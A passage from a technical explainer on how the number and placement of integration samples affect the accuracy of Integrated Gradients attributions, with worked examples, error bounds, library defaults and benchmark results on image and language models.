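One sample gives gradient times input, which is 0. Four samples give a worse estimate than three because one of the four falls exactly on the kink and adds nothing. With m samples, the estimate is 1 − 1/m for odd m and 1 − 2/m for even m, so an extra sample can make the result worse even though the error shrinks as m grows. Every m from 39 upwards gives at least 0.95. If the software took the slope of a ReLU at 0 to be 1 instead of 0, every even m would give exactly 1.

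### A steep rise between two samples

A class score can rise much more abruptly than f does. Suppose the score at position α on the line is

g(α) = sigmoid(100(α − 0.1)),

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. This score goes from 0.1 to 0.9 between α = 0.078 and α = 0.122 and is almost flat elsewhere. By completeness, the attributions should add up to g(1) − g(0), which is 1 to four decimal places. The right-endpoint sum gives these totals instead:

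| Samples (m) | Spacing | Sum of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.0009 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.002 |

With five samples, the first is at α = 0.2, after the rise has ended, so the map is nearly blank. With ten, the first sample falls on the steepest point of the curve, where the slope is 25. Multiplying that slope by a tenth of the line gives two and a half times the actual rise. This error depends partly on where the samples happen to fall. If the rise were centred on α = 0.15, the same ten samples would fall on either side of it and give a total of 0.13.

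The sum becomes reliable once several samples fall within the rise. At m = 50, three samples lie between α = 0.078 and α = 0.122. At m = 10, nearly the whole map comes from the image at a tenth of its full brightness, so IG is in effect a single gradient map computed at that dimmed image instead of the original.

GoogLeNet's dimming curves mostly level off at about α = 0.2, so about four of 20 evenly spaced samples fall on the informative part of the line. The other 16 take just as much computation but contribute little, which is why some later methods space the samples unevenly.

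### How the error shrinks with more samples

To see how quickly each rule improves with more samples, let u(α) be one pixel's change multiplied by its derivative at position α. The pixel's IG attribution is the average of u over the line, which the right-endpoint sum approximates by averaging u over the m sample positions.

Within one stretch of width 1/m, u differs from its value at the right end by roughly its slope times the distance to that end. The average distance is 1/(2m). Adding up these differences over all stretches gives

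estimate − true attribution ≈ (u(1) − u(0)) / (2m).

Doubling the number of samples, m, halves the error. A left-endpoint sum, which starts at the baseline and stops one step short of the image, has an error of the same size and the opposite sign.

Zhang and colleagues measured this decline for a left-endpoint sum on 32-by-32-pixel bird photographs, using their learned paths instead of straight lines. The sum of the attributions differed from the score change by 19.3% with 10 samples, 5.34% with 50 and 1.34% with 200. Using 20 times as many samples cut the error by a factor of about 14, fairly close to the rate the formula predicts.

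The trapezoid rule takes the mean of the left-endpoint and right-endpoint sums, so their main errors cancel. The midpoint rule places each sample in the middle of its stretch, where overestimates on one side offset underestimates on the other. For both rules, the error that remains comes from the curvature of u. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) states the standard bound for the midpoint rule:

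|estimate − true value| ≤ max |u″| / (24m²).

The bound for the trapezoid rule is twice as large. With either rule, doubling m cuts the error to about a quarter if u is smooth. *Attributing Emergence* also tested this on a system of 10,000 simulated agents, where a formula gives the exact attributions. The relative error of the midpoint rule fell from 0.004 with 5 samples to 0.0000011 with 300, so using 60 times as many samples cut the error by a factor of about 3,600, or 60 squared.

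For a confident softmax score and a black baseline, switching from an endpoint sum to the trapezoid rule may improve accuracy very little. The factor p(1 − p) makes the gradient tiny at both ends of the line, so u(1) − u(0) is close to zero. In the steep example with 20 samples, the left-endpoint, right-endpoint and trapezoid sums all come to 1.32, and the midpoint rule gives 0.71. All four have too few samples in the part of the line where the score rises.

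### Jumps in the gradient

ReLU networks violate the assumption behind the faster rate. Their logits are piecewise linear along the line, so u is constant between kinks and jumps at each kink. If u jumps by J within a stretch, an endpoint sum can be wrong by up to J/m, and the midpoint and trapezoid rules by up to J/(2m). All of these errors shrink only in proportion to 1/m.

Better weights can't fix this in general, because the samples on either side of a jump are the same wherever the jump falls between them, so they don't determine how much of the interval lies on each side of it. In a network with many kinks, errors of opposite sign partly cancel. If the individual jumps are small, u may also look smooth at coarse spacings, and the error would then fall quickly at first and at the slower rate later.

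The next table compares the rules on a smooth function, F(x) = x³ between 0 and 1, and a kinked one, the toy function f, this time between 0 and 3 so that the kink lies a third of the way along the line. The correct attribution is 1 in every column.

| Rule | x³, m = 10 | x³, m = 100 | f, m = 10 | f, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | 0.855 | 0.98505 | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Right endpoint | 1.155 | 1.01505 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
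| Midpoint | 0.9975 | 0.999975 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| Trapezoid (m + 1 gradients) | 1.005 | 1.00005 | 1.05 | 1.005 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1 | 1 | 1.057 | 0.994 |
| Random positions | 1 ± 0.28 | 1 ± 0.09 | 1 ± 0.45 | 1 ± 0.14 |

Ten times as many samples reduce the error of the midpoint and trapezoid rules a hundredfold for x³ but only about tenfold for f. For f, the midpoint rule is no more accurate than the right-endpoint sum.

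### Random positions

A program can also draw the positions at random between 0 and 1. The estimate is then correct on average, even with a single sample, but individual estimates vary. If σ is the standard deviation of u along the line, the mean of m independent draws has a standard deviation of σ/√m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many samples.

For the toy function between 0 and 2, u is 2 on half of the line and 0 on the other, so σ = 1. With 100 samples, random sampling has a typical error of 0.1, while the right-endpoint sum is off by 0.02.

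Random positions along the line make more sense when the baselines are random too, as in expected gradients. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this method with the evenly spaced sum in ordinary IG. Random baselines already cause variation in the estimate, so a careful sum along each line would use most of the computation to reduce the smaller source of error.

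*IGU-LoRA* (2026), which uses IG to score a network's weights instead of its inputs, combines the two approaches by using the trapezoid rule's evenly spaced grid but computing gradients at only a random selection of the interior points. Its error analysis has one part for the grid spacing, which shrinks only as the grid gets finer, and another for the random selection, which shrinks only as more points are drawn.

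### Gauss-Legendre quadrature

A quadrature rule estimates an integral from a finite number of values. The rules above fix the positions in advance and give all or nearly all samples the same weight. Gauss-Legendre quadrature instead sets both the positions and the weights to make the estimate as accurate as possible for polynomials. With m samples, there are 2m positions and weights to set, as many as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2m − 1. The rule gives the exact integral for every polynomial up to that degree.

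With two samples, the positions are about 0.211 and 0.789 and both weights are 1/2. For F(x) = x³, whose derivative is 3x², this gives

(3 × 0.211² + 3 × 0.789²) / 2 = 1,

apart from rounding, whereas the right-endpoint sum is still off by 1.5% with 100 samples. With three samples, the positions are 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887, and the weights are 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. Tables list the positions on a scale from −1 to 1, so software has to convert each tabulated position t to (t + 1)/2 and halve the weights. The samples lie closer together near the two ends of the line, but none falls exactly on an end.

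*A Polynomial Architecture—Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann—Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network designed to use this property. The network works on graphs, such as molecules, and replaces each ReLU with a quadratic function. Each layer of quadratic functions can double the degree, so four layers give a polynomial of degree at most 16, whose derivative has degree at most 15. Eight samples are then enough to compute the integral exactly, and in the paper's tests the error did drop to the level of 32-bit rounding at eight samples. On five datasets, the network's accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of a comparable ordinary network's.

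Feng and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover ReLUs or softmax scores. They also point to an earlier result for networks that need only one sample. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, multiplying the image by α multiplies every logit by α. The gradient is then the same along the whole line from a zero baseline, so a single sample gives the exact attributions. Ordinary image classifiers do have bias terms, so they need the sum over multiple samples.

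On a ReLU network, Gauss-Legendre quadrature loses its special advantage. Captum's guide includes an example of this but no discussion of it. The example applies the rule with 100 samples to ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) at (5, 2), with a zero baseline. This function starts to rise a third of the way along the line, so the exact attributions are 10/3 and −4/3. The guide's output is 3.3428 and −1.3371, which add up to 2.0057 instead of 2.

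In another example from the guide, the kink lies exactly halfway along the path, and the total is correct to about 0.00001. This accuracy comes from the symmetry of the example, because an even number of Gauss-Legendre samples puts half of the weight on each side of the midpoint.

The rule is no protection against a steep rise either. For the sigmoid score with ten samples, it gives a total of about 0.29.

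### The completeness gap

For a real classifier, nobody knows the correct attributions, so a user can't measure the error of each pixel directly. But completeness fixes their correct total, and two runs of the network are enough to compute it. The completeness gap compares the two:

gap = sum of the computed attributions − (F(x) − F(x′)).

Captum returns this gap on request as the "convergence delta". Calculating it takes almost no extra computation, because a right-endpoint sum already includes a forward run on the image, and the trapezoid rule includes runs on both the image and the baseline.

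Feng and colleagues prove that the gap between the sum of all attributions and the score change equals the error from averaging the score's slope over the samples instead of the whole line. As in the proof of completeness, the pixels' terms at each sample add up to g′(α), the slope of the score along the line. The sum of all attributions is therefore the average of g′ over the samples, while the score change is its exact average over the line.

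A large gap proves that some attributions are wrong. In the steep example, the gap is about −1 with 5 samples, 1.5 with 10 and 0.002 with 50. The gap also helps find programming errors. In Nain's code, which makes every attribution 127.5 times too large, the gap would stay large however many samples the user added.

A small gap proves much less, because pixels' errors can cancel. Take

F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + x₁² − x₂²

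at the image (1, 1) with a black baseline. On the line, both pixels equal α, so the derivatives are 1/2 + 2α and 1/2 − 2α. Their averages, 1.5 and −0.5, are the exact attributions. The right-endpoint sum averages α over 1/m, 2/m, …, 1, which gives 1/2 + 1/(2m) instead of 1/2. The estimates are therefore

1.5 + 1/m and −0.5 − 1/m.

The two attribution estimates are 2.5 and −1.5 with one sample, and 1.6 and −0.6 with ten. They add up to 1 for every m, which equals F(1, 1) − F(0, 0), so the gap is always zero. The partial derivative with respect to the first input rises along the line while the one for the second input falls by the same amount, so the score grows at a constant rate. The sum of the attributions therefore has no error, even though the individual estimates change with m.

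The midpoint and trapezoid rules are exact for this function because its derivatives change at a constant rate. With cubes instead of squares, these rules have the same problem. Cancellation can occur in far more ways among the pixels of a photograph than between two pixels.

Software and papers often express the gap as a percentage of the score change. This makes images comparable, but the percentage can become huge when the image and the baseline have nearly the same score. In that case the absolute gap is more informative.

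### Published advice and library defaults

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 samples are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5%. It recommends checking that the attributions add up to roughly the score difference, and increasing m if they don't. This check measures the completeness gap, which cannot confirm that each pixel's value is within 5%.

For a translation network, the same paper used 100 to 1,000 samples because the network is highly non-linear. Later guides extended the range. Nain gives the recommended range as 20 to 1,000, and TensorFlow's tutorial warns that an accurate result can take thousands. The tutorial uses 240 samples for an image of a fireboat and 55 for one of a giant panda, with the same type of network as the original paper.

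Most software nevertheless uses the same default number of samples. The table includes Seldon's Alibi library, whose settings appear in *alibi.explainers.integrated_gradients*, and DEEL's Xplique library.

| Software | Default m | Default rule | Images per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | 50 | Gauss-Legendre | All, unless the user sets a limit |
| Alibi (Seldon) | 50 | Gauss-Legendre | 100 |
| Xplique (DEEL) | 50 | Trapezoid | 32 |
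| TensorFlow tutorial | 50 | Trapezoid | 32 |
| Keras example (Nain) | 50 | Trapezoid | 1 |

Fifty steps is near the lower end of the published range, so it is a reasonable starting point but doesn't guarantee accuracy. The tutorial and the Keras example compute 51 gradients for 50 steps because the trapezoid rule uses both ends of the line.

Captum uses Gauss-Legendre by default on the grounds that it "approximates the fastest". This is true for smooth functions, but Gauss-Legendre has no such advantage in the kinked example above. DEEL uses the trapezoid rule rather than a left-endpoint sum on the grounds that it is more accurate, which again matters most when the gradient is smooth and differs between the two ends.

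Captum and Alibi also offer left-endpoint, right-endpoint, midpoint and trapezoid sums. Alibi's trapezoid option has a small flaw, visible in Seldon's *Source code for alibi.utils.approximation_methods*, a module copied from Captum. The code places n samples from 0 to 1, including both ends, which creates n − 1 intervals. It weights each sample by 1/n and then halves the first and last weights, so the weights add up to 1 − 1/n instead of 1.

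With 50 samples, every attribution is 2% too small, even for a linear model, where a single gradient would give the exact answer. The pattern of the map doesn't change, but the missing 2% appears in the completeness gap. Dividing the attributions by 1 − 1/n corrects the error. The TensorFlow and Keras code averages neighbouring gradients in pairs and doesn't have this problem.

### Doubling until the gap and the map settle

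Because the gap can miss errors that cancel, it helps to check the map itself as well. A user can do both by repeatedly doubling m:

1. Compute the attributions with a moderate number of samples, such as 50, and record the gap.
2. Double m and compute both again.
3. Compare the two maps pixel by pixel, before any rescaling for display.
4. Stop when the gap is below a chosen limit, such as 5% of the score change, and the map has hardly changed. Otherwise, double m again.

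Each check catches errors the other can miss. If both sums miss a steep rise, the two maps can agree because both are almost blank, but the gap reveals the missing rise. In the example with the squares, the gap is zero throughout, but the first attribution changes from 2.5 to 2 to 1.75 as m goes from 1 to 2 to 4. If a nonzero gap doesn't shrink at all as m grows, the likely cause is a programming error, such as taking gradients of the softmax score and comparing their sum with a change in logits.

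Doubling the number of samples in a right-endpoint sum from m to 2m requires only m new gradients, because a program can reuse the gradients it already has. The new samples are at the midpoints of the m intervals, and the new estimate is the mean of the old estimate and the midpoint sum. In the steep example, the right-endpoint sum with 20 samples gives 1.32 and the midpoint sum gives 0.71, so 40 samples give about 1.01. The trapezoid rule can reuse gradients in the same way. Gauss-Legendre positions change with m, so each doubling requires all new gradients, but all the runs together still use fewer than twice as many gradients as the last run.

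*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting weather-forecasting networks, follows much the same procedure. It records the gap for increasing m and the correlation between the attributions with m and with 2m samples. For the 50 predictions with the largest errors, four samples recovered a median of 96% of the change in output, though the gap was above 5% for some predictions. The maps with four and eight samples were well correlated. The tool uses four samples by default for speed, and *GNN-VIEW* recommends eight to users with a graphics processor.

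*GNN-VIEW* also compared four samples with 64 for a forecast of Hurricane Laura. The maps looked very similar, but a humidity field and a temperature field swapped places in the ranking of inputs. Users who care about the exact order of the most important inputs may therefore need more samples than those who only look at the heatmap. Four samples would be far too few for a function like f, which would get an attribution of 0.5 instead of 1. The weather network predicts quantities such as temperature and has no softmax, which may be one reason so few samples are enough for it.

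A correlation ignores the overall size of the attributions and would still be 1 if they all doubled between two runs, so it is only useful together with the gap. Instead of doubling the number of samples, two image studies compared their maps with those from a run with many samples. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) used 300 samples as its reference and settled on 128. *Visual-TCAV* (2024), which applies IG to an inner layer, found almost the same ranking with 20 samples as with 300.

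The number of samples can vary between inputs. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 samples for 123 of its 128 reference cases and 2,048 for the other five. This took 73,216 gradient computations, not counting the earlier runs and checks, whereas 2,048 samples for every case would have taken 262,144.

Attributions can pass both checks and still be wrong. Suppose that at α = 0.06 one pixel causes a very steep rise in the score and another causes an equally steep fall, each only a few thousandths wide. Sums with 5 and 10 samples both miss these changes, so their maps agree, and the gap is zero because the missing positive and negative attributions cancel. Starting with more samples makes this less likely, but no finite set of samples can rule it out for an arbitrary function.

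## How many samples real image classifiers need

Doubling the number of samples until the gap and the map stop changing works for a single image, but with thousands of photographs it is easier to know a safe number in advance. For one widely used ImageNet classifier, roughly 160 samples, about three times the usual library default, are needed for the attributions to add up to the score change within 5%. Results of tests that use only the ranking of the pixels level off with far fewer samples.

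### The gap on 40,000 photographs

Swain and Singhi (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, measured the completeness gap of InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet, on the about 40,000 ImageNet validation photographs that the network labels correctly. They expressed each gap as a fraction of the score change. The average gap was 0.708 with 16 evenly spaced samples, 0.374 with 32, 0.166 with 64 and 0.066 with 128.

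With 128 samples, the gap is still above the 5% target. The first doubling cut the gap by a factor of 1.9 and the last by 2.5. If the trend continues, the gap will reach 5% at between 155 and 170 samples. Interpolating between 32 and 64 samples gives a gap of about 22% at 50, the default in most libraries. These libraries use other rules than a plain endpoint sum, but that may not help much when the softmax score is confident.

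The gap shrinks slowly because the score rises early and quickly. Swain and Singhi found that the gradients change fastest near α = 0.1, where the network first recognises the dimmed photograph. With 16 evenly spaced samples, only one or two fall near that point. Swain and Singhi attribute the early rise to InceptionV3's training, which included random brightness changes. If they are right, a network that classifies dark pictures better needs more samples, because its score rises over a shorter part of the line.

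The gap is also only a lower bound on the total error of the pixels. If e_i is the error of pixel i, then

|Σ_i e_i| ≤ Σ_i |e_i|,

because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the sum on the left. At 16 samples, the pixels' errors therefore add up to at least 71% of the score change on average. The 0.066 at 128 samples puts no upper limit on them. To find out how much larger the errors are than the gap, one needs the exact attributions.

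### Exact attributions with ExactLine

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute integrated gradients exactly for piecewise-linear networks. Their algorithm, ExactLine, splits the line from baseline to image into pieces on which the network is affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). The gradient is constant within each piece, so one sample per piece is enough.

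ExactLine works through the network layer by layer, cutting the line wherever a layer adds a kink. Weighted sums add none. If a ReLU's input changes linearly from a to b, and a and b have opposite signs, the input crosses zero at the fraction a/(a − b) of the way, and ExactLine cuts the line there. Within each piece, the inputs to the next layer again change linearly, so the same calculation applies. For max-pooling, the cuts fall where a different value becomes the largest. ExactLine then takes the gradient at the middle of each piece, multiplies it by the pixels' change over that piece, and adds up the results.

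In the two-pixel network 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − 0.5x₂), the ReLU's input falls from 1 at the black baseline to −0.5 at the image (1, 1), crossing zero two-thirds of the way along the line. The gradient is (1, 0.5) before that point and (0, 0) after it, so two gradients, each weighted by the fraction of the line it covers, give the exact attributions, (2/3, 1/3).

Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they looked for the number of samples at which the attributions add up to approximately the score change, the check Sundararajan, Taly and Yan recommend. They then compared the attributions computed with that many samples to the exact ones. The mean relative error was about 25% for two networks and 45% for the third.

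| Network | Error when the sum looks right | Gradients for exact IG | Samples for 5% true error: left endpoint | Right endpoint | Trapezoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| convsmall | 24.95% | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
| convmedium | 24.05% | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| convbig | 45.34% | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

Luck probably explains part of this error. Sotoudeh and Thakur found images for which 5 samples gave a very accurate result while 4 or 6 gave a very poor one. The sum can also be right by accident, and a user who raises m only until the first success will often stop at such an accident. Requiring the gap to stay small for several larger values of m is safer.

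The right-hand columns of the table come from a second experiment with this kind of precaution. Sotoudeh and Thakur raised m until the attributions came within 5% of the exact ones and stayed there for up to five more samples. They left out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so the averages are somewhat too low for the full test set. The trapezoid rule needed the fewest samples in all three networks, and Sotoudeh and Thakur recommend it over the left-endpoint sum. But each network had images for which the trapezoid rule was less accurate than either endpoint sum, as expected where the gradient jumps.

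ExactLine takes too much time and memory for routine use on large networks. It needed about 14,000 gradients per image for convbig. Swain and Singhi cite this figure for large models, but convbig is large only by the standards of CIFAR10. On large ImageNet networks, ExactLine ran for more than an hour, mainly because of the max-pooling layers, and storing the activations for thousands of cuts can take hundreds of gigabytes. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running it on a test set where that is feasible and using the results to choose m for everyday use.

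ExactLine does not work on vision transformers. Their layer normalisation divides activations by the activations' own standard deviation, and their attention layers multiply activations by weights that depend on other activations. Neither operation is piecewise linear, so the gradient changes continuously along the line. Swain and Singhi extend the objection to InceptionV3 and ResNet, but these networks ordinarily use batch normalisation, which ExactLine supports because it only rescales activations when its averages are fixed. For these networks, the obstacle is the amount of computation. A final softmax is not piecewise linear either, so the exact result applies to logits.

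### Placing samples where the score changes

Evenly spaced samples mostly fall where the score has already levelled off. *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (Bhat and Raychowdhury, 2023) describes a method that moves samples to the part of the line where the score rises. The method divides the line into a few equal intervals, runs the network forwards at their boundaries, and records how much the softmax score changes across each one. It then allocates samples to each interval in proportion to the square root of that change and spaces them evenly within it.

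One of Bhat and Raychowdhury's photographs has a score of 0.83 at α = 0.25 and 0.89 at full brightness. Suppose the path is divided into four equal intervals, the score starts near zero, and the last 0.06 of the increase is spread equally over the last three intervals. Out of 100 samples, the square-root rule puts about 68 in the first interval and 11 in each of the others. A rule proportional to the change itself would put about 93 in the first and 2 in each of the others. Bhat and Raychowdhury chose the square root because they found that a proportional rule left almost no samples for the flatter intervals.

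The square root also has a mathematical justification. The error of an endpoint sum within an interval is roughly proportional to c/n, where c is the change in the gradient across the interval and n is the number of samples there. Suppose two intervals have changes of 9 and 1 and share 20 samples. Splitting the samples equally gives an error of 9/10 + 1/10 = 1 in these units, and splitting them in proportion to the changes, 18 and 2, gives the same error. Splitting them in proportion to the square roots of the changes, 15 and 5, gives the minimum error, 9/15 + 1/5 = 0.8. This argument uses the change in the gradient, but Bhat and Raychowdhury use the change in the score as a practical substitute, since a score needs only a forward run.

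For the steep sigmoid score from the previous section, 20 evenly spaced samples give a total of 1.32 instead of 1. Placing 17 of the 20 in the first quarter of the line and one in each of the other quarters gives a total of 1.00.

With InceptionV3 on ImageNet, the scheme needed 2.7 times fewer samples than even spacing to reach a gap of 0.02 (in units of the softmax score) and 3.6 times fewer to reach a gap of 0.005. The running time fell by factors of 2.6 and 3.6, and the forward passes that determine how many samples each interval gets took 0.2% to 3.2% of the total. Using more than eight intervals made the results worse because some intervals again got almost no samples.

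Maps with equal gaps may not be equally accurate, however. If one pixel's gradient rises within an interval while another's falls, the score may barely change, so the scheme gives that interval few samples even though both pixels' attributions require more. If the resulting errors cancel, they won't show up in the gap. Comparing the maps with exact attributions on a small network would show whether the speedup also holds for individual pixels.

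### One set of positions for each network

The scheme above needs a few extra forward runs for each image. Swain and Singhi instead fix the positions once for each network, with a method they call RiemannOpt. They start from a bound on the error of a left-endpoint sum with uneven spacing:

error ≲ ½ × Σ_k |u′(α_k)| × h_k².

u is a pixel's change multiplied by its derivative, as before, and h_k is the distance from sample k to the next one. The samples should be close together where u changes quickly.

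To estimate how quickly u changes, they computed gradients at 128 positions for 200 random photographs and averaged |u′| over the pixels and photographs. They then used a numerical search to find the positions that minimise the bound. This preparation takes about as much computation as producing maps for the 200 photographs. The curves for individual photographs looked much the same, which suggests that the best positions depend more on the path and the network's training than on the photograph.

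The tests applied the method to IG and to two variants that use other paths. Blur IG goes from a heavily blurred copy of the image to the sharp one, and Guided IG chooses its path step by step, based on the gradients along the way. The table gives the average relative gap.

| Samples | IG, even spacing | IG, RiemannOpt | Blur IG, even spacing | Blur IG, RiemannOpt | Guided IG, even spacing | Guided IG, RiemannOpt |
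|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 0.886 | 0.269 | 0.786 | 0.666 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.223 | 0.554 | 0.123 | 0.788 | 0.731 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.123 | 0.268 | 0.058 | 0.725 | 0.711 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.114 | 0.041 | 0.612 | 0.610 |

For ordinary IG, 16 samples at optimised positions do nearly as well as 32 evenly spaced ones, and 32 optimised samples do about as well as 50 evenly spaced ones. At 128 samples, optimised positions no longer do better than even spacing. The paper's largest reported saving, a factor of four, comes from Blur IG, where 16 optimised samples match 64 evenly spaced ones. The image on the Blur IG path becomes recognisable only at about α = 0.8, so even spacing wastes most of the samples.

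The gap for Guided IG hardly shrinks with more samples under either spacing. Swain and Singhi point out that Guided IG's path changes with the number and position of the samples, which violates an assumption behind their bound.

It is less clear why the advantage disappears for IG, especially since Bhat and Raychowdhury found larger savings at smaller gaps. They fit the allotment to each image, which may matter more once the coarse errors are gone. Another possible reason is that RiemannOpt minimises a bound on the errors of single pixels, while the table shows only the error of their sum. With 128 evenly spaced samples, much of the error may already cancel in the sum, so RiemannOpt could improve the pixels' values without reducing the gap.

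RiemannOpt offers little to someone who wants a 5% gap on an ordinary IG map. It is more useful when there is time for only 16 or 32 samples, although the average gap is still 40% with 16 samples and 22% with 32.

### Test scores settle earlier than the gap

Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated earlier experiments on IG with 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 samples. They used ten ImageNet classifiers, a black baseline, and between 33,000 and 39,000 correctly labelled photographs for each network. One of their measures was the insertion score, which tracks the class score as pixels are added in order of attribution, so higher is better. The table lists the insertion scores of plain IG for four of the networks, along with the gap that Swain and Singhi measured for InceptionV3.

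| Samples | Gap, InceptionV3 | Insertion, InceptionV3 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 | ResNet152V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | not measured | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| 16 | 0.708 | 0.125 | 0.115 | 0.048 | 0.173 |
| 32 | 0.374 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.048 | 0.176 |
| 64 | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.181 |
| 128 | 0.066 | 0.135 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.197 |

Going from 16 to 128 samples reduces InceptionV3's gap by more than 90% but raises its insertion score only from 0.125 to 0.135. Singhi and Kumari conclude from their InceptionV3 results that each extra sample beyond about 32 adds little. The two largest ResNets are exceptions. ResNet152V2's score rises more between 64 and 128 samples than over all the earlier doublings together, and ResNet101V2's rises from 0.171 to 0.184 over the same interval. Both scores may still have been rising when the sweep stopped.

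Insertion scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so making every attribution 70% too large doesn't change them. The small differences in score could therefore mean that 16 samples already rank the pixels nearly as well as 128 do. They could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect improvements in maps that score poorly. In both cases, a user who reads attributions as shares of the class score cannot rely on similar insertion scores to show that those shares are accurate.

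Methods that build on IG's samples can be much more sensitive than IG itself to the number of samples. On InceptionV3, the score of one such method, IDGI, went from 0.195 with 8 samples to 0.419 with 128. Two methods may therefore compare differently when the number of samples changes.

Singhi and Kumari took about nine hours per method and network to compute the maps with 128 samples on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor. That is roughly one second per photograph. Going from 50 to 160 samples would add less than a second per photograph, so using fewer samples matters for large collections and live systems but hardly for someone examining a few pictures.

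### Vision transformers

A similar sweep for vision transformers is hard to find. Kavak and Wachinger tested PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer, alongside the convolutional network ResNet-50, but they used 100 samples for plain IG throughout. Their results show how good the maps were with 100 samples, but not how quickly the error fell as the number of samples increased. Among other image studies from 2026, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* uses 50 Gauss-Legendre samples and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* uses 200 samples, both with a zero baseline.

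The closest evidence comes from transformers that process text. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compared nine sample counts between 100 and 1,500. For the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the completeness gap changed little beyond about 500 samples. Qwen's gap varied more and settled more slowly, so the paper used 1,000 samples for it. These models take word vectors rather than pixels as input, so the numbers do not carry over directly to image classifiers. But they are far above the range that is enough for InceptionV3, and the difference between Qwen and the other three shows that even similar transformers can need different numbers of samples.

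The vision transformer PVT-v2-B2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, so its gradient doesn't jump at kinks. The midpoint and trapezoid rules should therefore gain accuracy at their faster rate once the samples are close enough together to follow the gradient's changes. Zhang and colleagues note that the midpoint rule needs no more gradients than an endpoint sum. On their learned paths it requires extra intermediate images, but on a straight line a program can compute those directly. Whether vision transformers reach the faster rate at 50 samples or only at several hundred remains to be measured.

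### More samples per line or more baselines

With a single fixed baseline, every sample goes on the same line. With random baselines, a user has to divide a budget of B gradients between the number of baselines, M, and the number of samples on each line, N. For random positions on the lines, the variance of a pixel's average attribution is

V_b/M + V_l/(M × N) = (N × V_b + V_l)/B.

V_b is the variance of the exact attributions across baselines, and V_l is the average variance along a line. For a fixed budget, the result grows with N, so one sample on each of B lines is best. Spacing the samples evenly would reduce only the second term, which is already divided by the whole budget.

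The edge detector ReLU(x₁ − x₂) makes the difference concrete. For the image (1, 0) and uniform noise baselines, the first pixel's average attribution is 5/12, or about 0.42. V_b is about 0.050 and V_l about 0.044, which gives these typical errors for a budget of 100 gradients:

| Baselines | Samples per line | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.03 |

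Taking 100 samples on one line gives a very precise attribution for that line's baseline, but the baseline may be far from typical. Expected gradients avoids relying on a single baseline by drawing a new one for each sample. For example, *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* uses 50 samples, with baselines drawn from a pool of 100 training photographs. This requires as many gradients as the 50-sample IG map.

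With only one sample on each line, the user can no longer check completeness line by line. Random variation alone causes a gap in the overall total, which may hide a programming error. Taking a moderate number of samples on each of several lines preserves the check but increases the variance.

The benchmarks of Kavak and Wachinger also support using samples for different baselines. They compared straight lines from noise baselines with paths that all start from one noise baseline but change the pixels at different random rates. The table shows their ImageNet results. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the attributions of random groups of pixels match the drop in the logit or score when those pixels are replaced, so it depends on the attributions' values as well as their order.

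| Setting | Gradients | Insertion, PVT-v2-B2 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Faithfulness correlation, PVT-v2-B2 | Faithfulness correlation, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 line, 100 intervals | 101 | 0.463 | 0.163 | 0.063 | 0.049 |
| 9 random paths from 1 baseline, 11 intervals each | 108 | 0.538 | 0.199 | 0.046 | 0.028 |
| 16 random paths from 1 baseline, 100 intervals each | 1,616 | 0.554 | 0.225 | 0.067 | 0.046 |
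| 16 lines from 16 baselines, 100 intervals each | 1,616 | 0.598 | 0.271 | 0.176 | 0.151 |

With about 100 gradients, nine coarsely sampled paths rank the pixels better than one finely sampled line, but their faithfulness correlation is lower. This may be because coarse sums distort the values but mostly preserve their order, though the different paths could also contribute. With the same total of 1,616 gradients, using 16 baselines instead of one more than doubles the faithfulness correlation on both networks. Across all datasets and measures, the 16 baselines were significantly better in 40 of 48 comparisons and worse in one.

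The number of samples doesn't have to be the same for every baseline, and *XU-RS* uses more for some than for others. Without a comparison run that uses the larger number for every baseline, though, the accuracy lost by using fewer samples is unknown.

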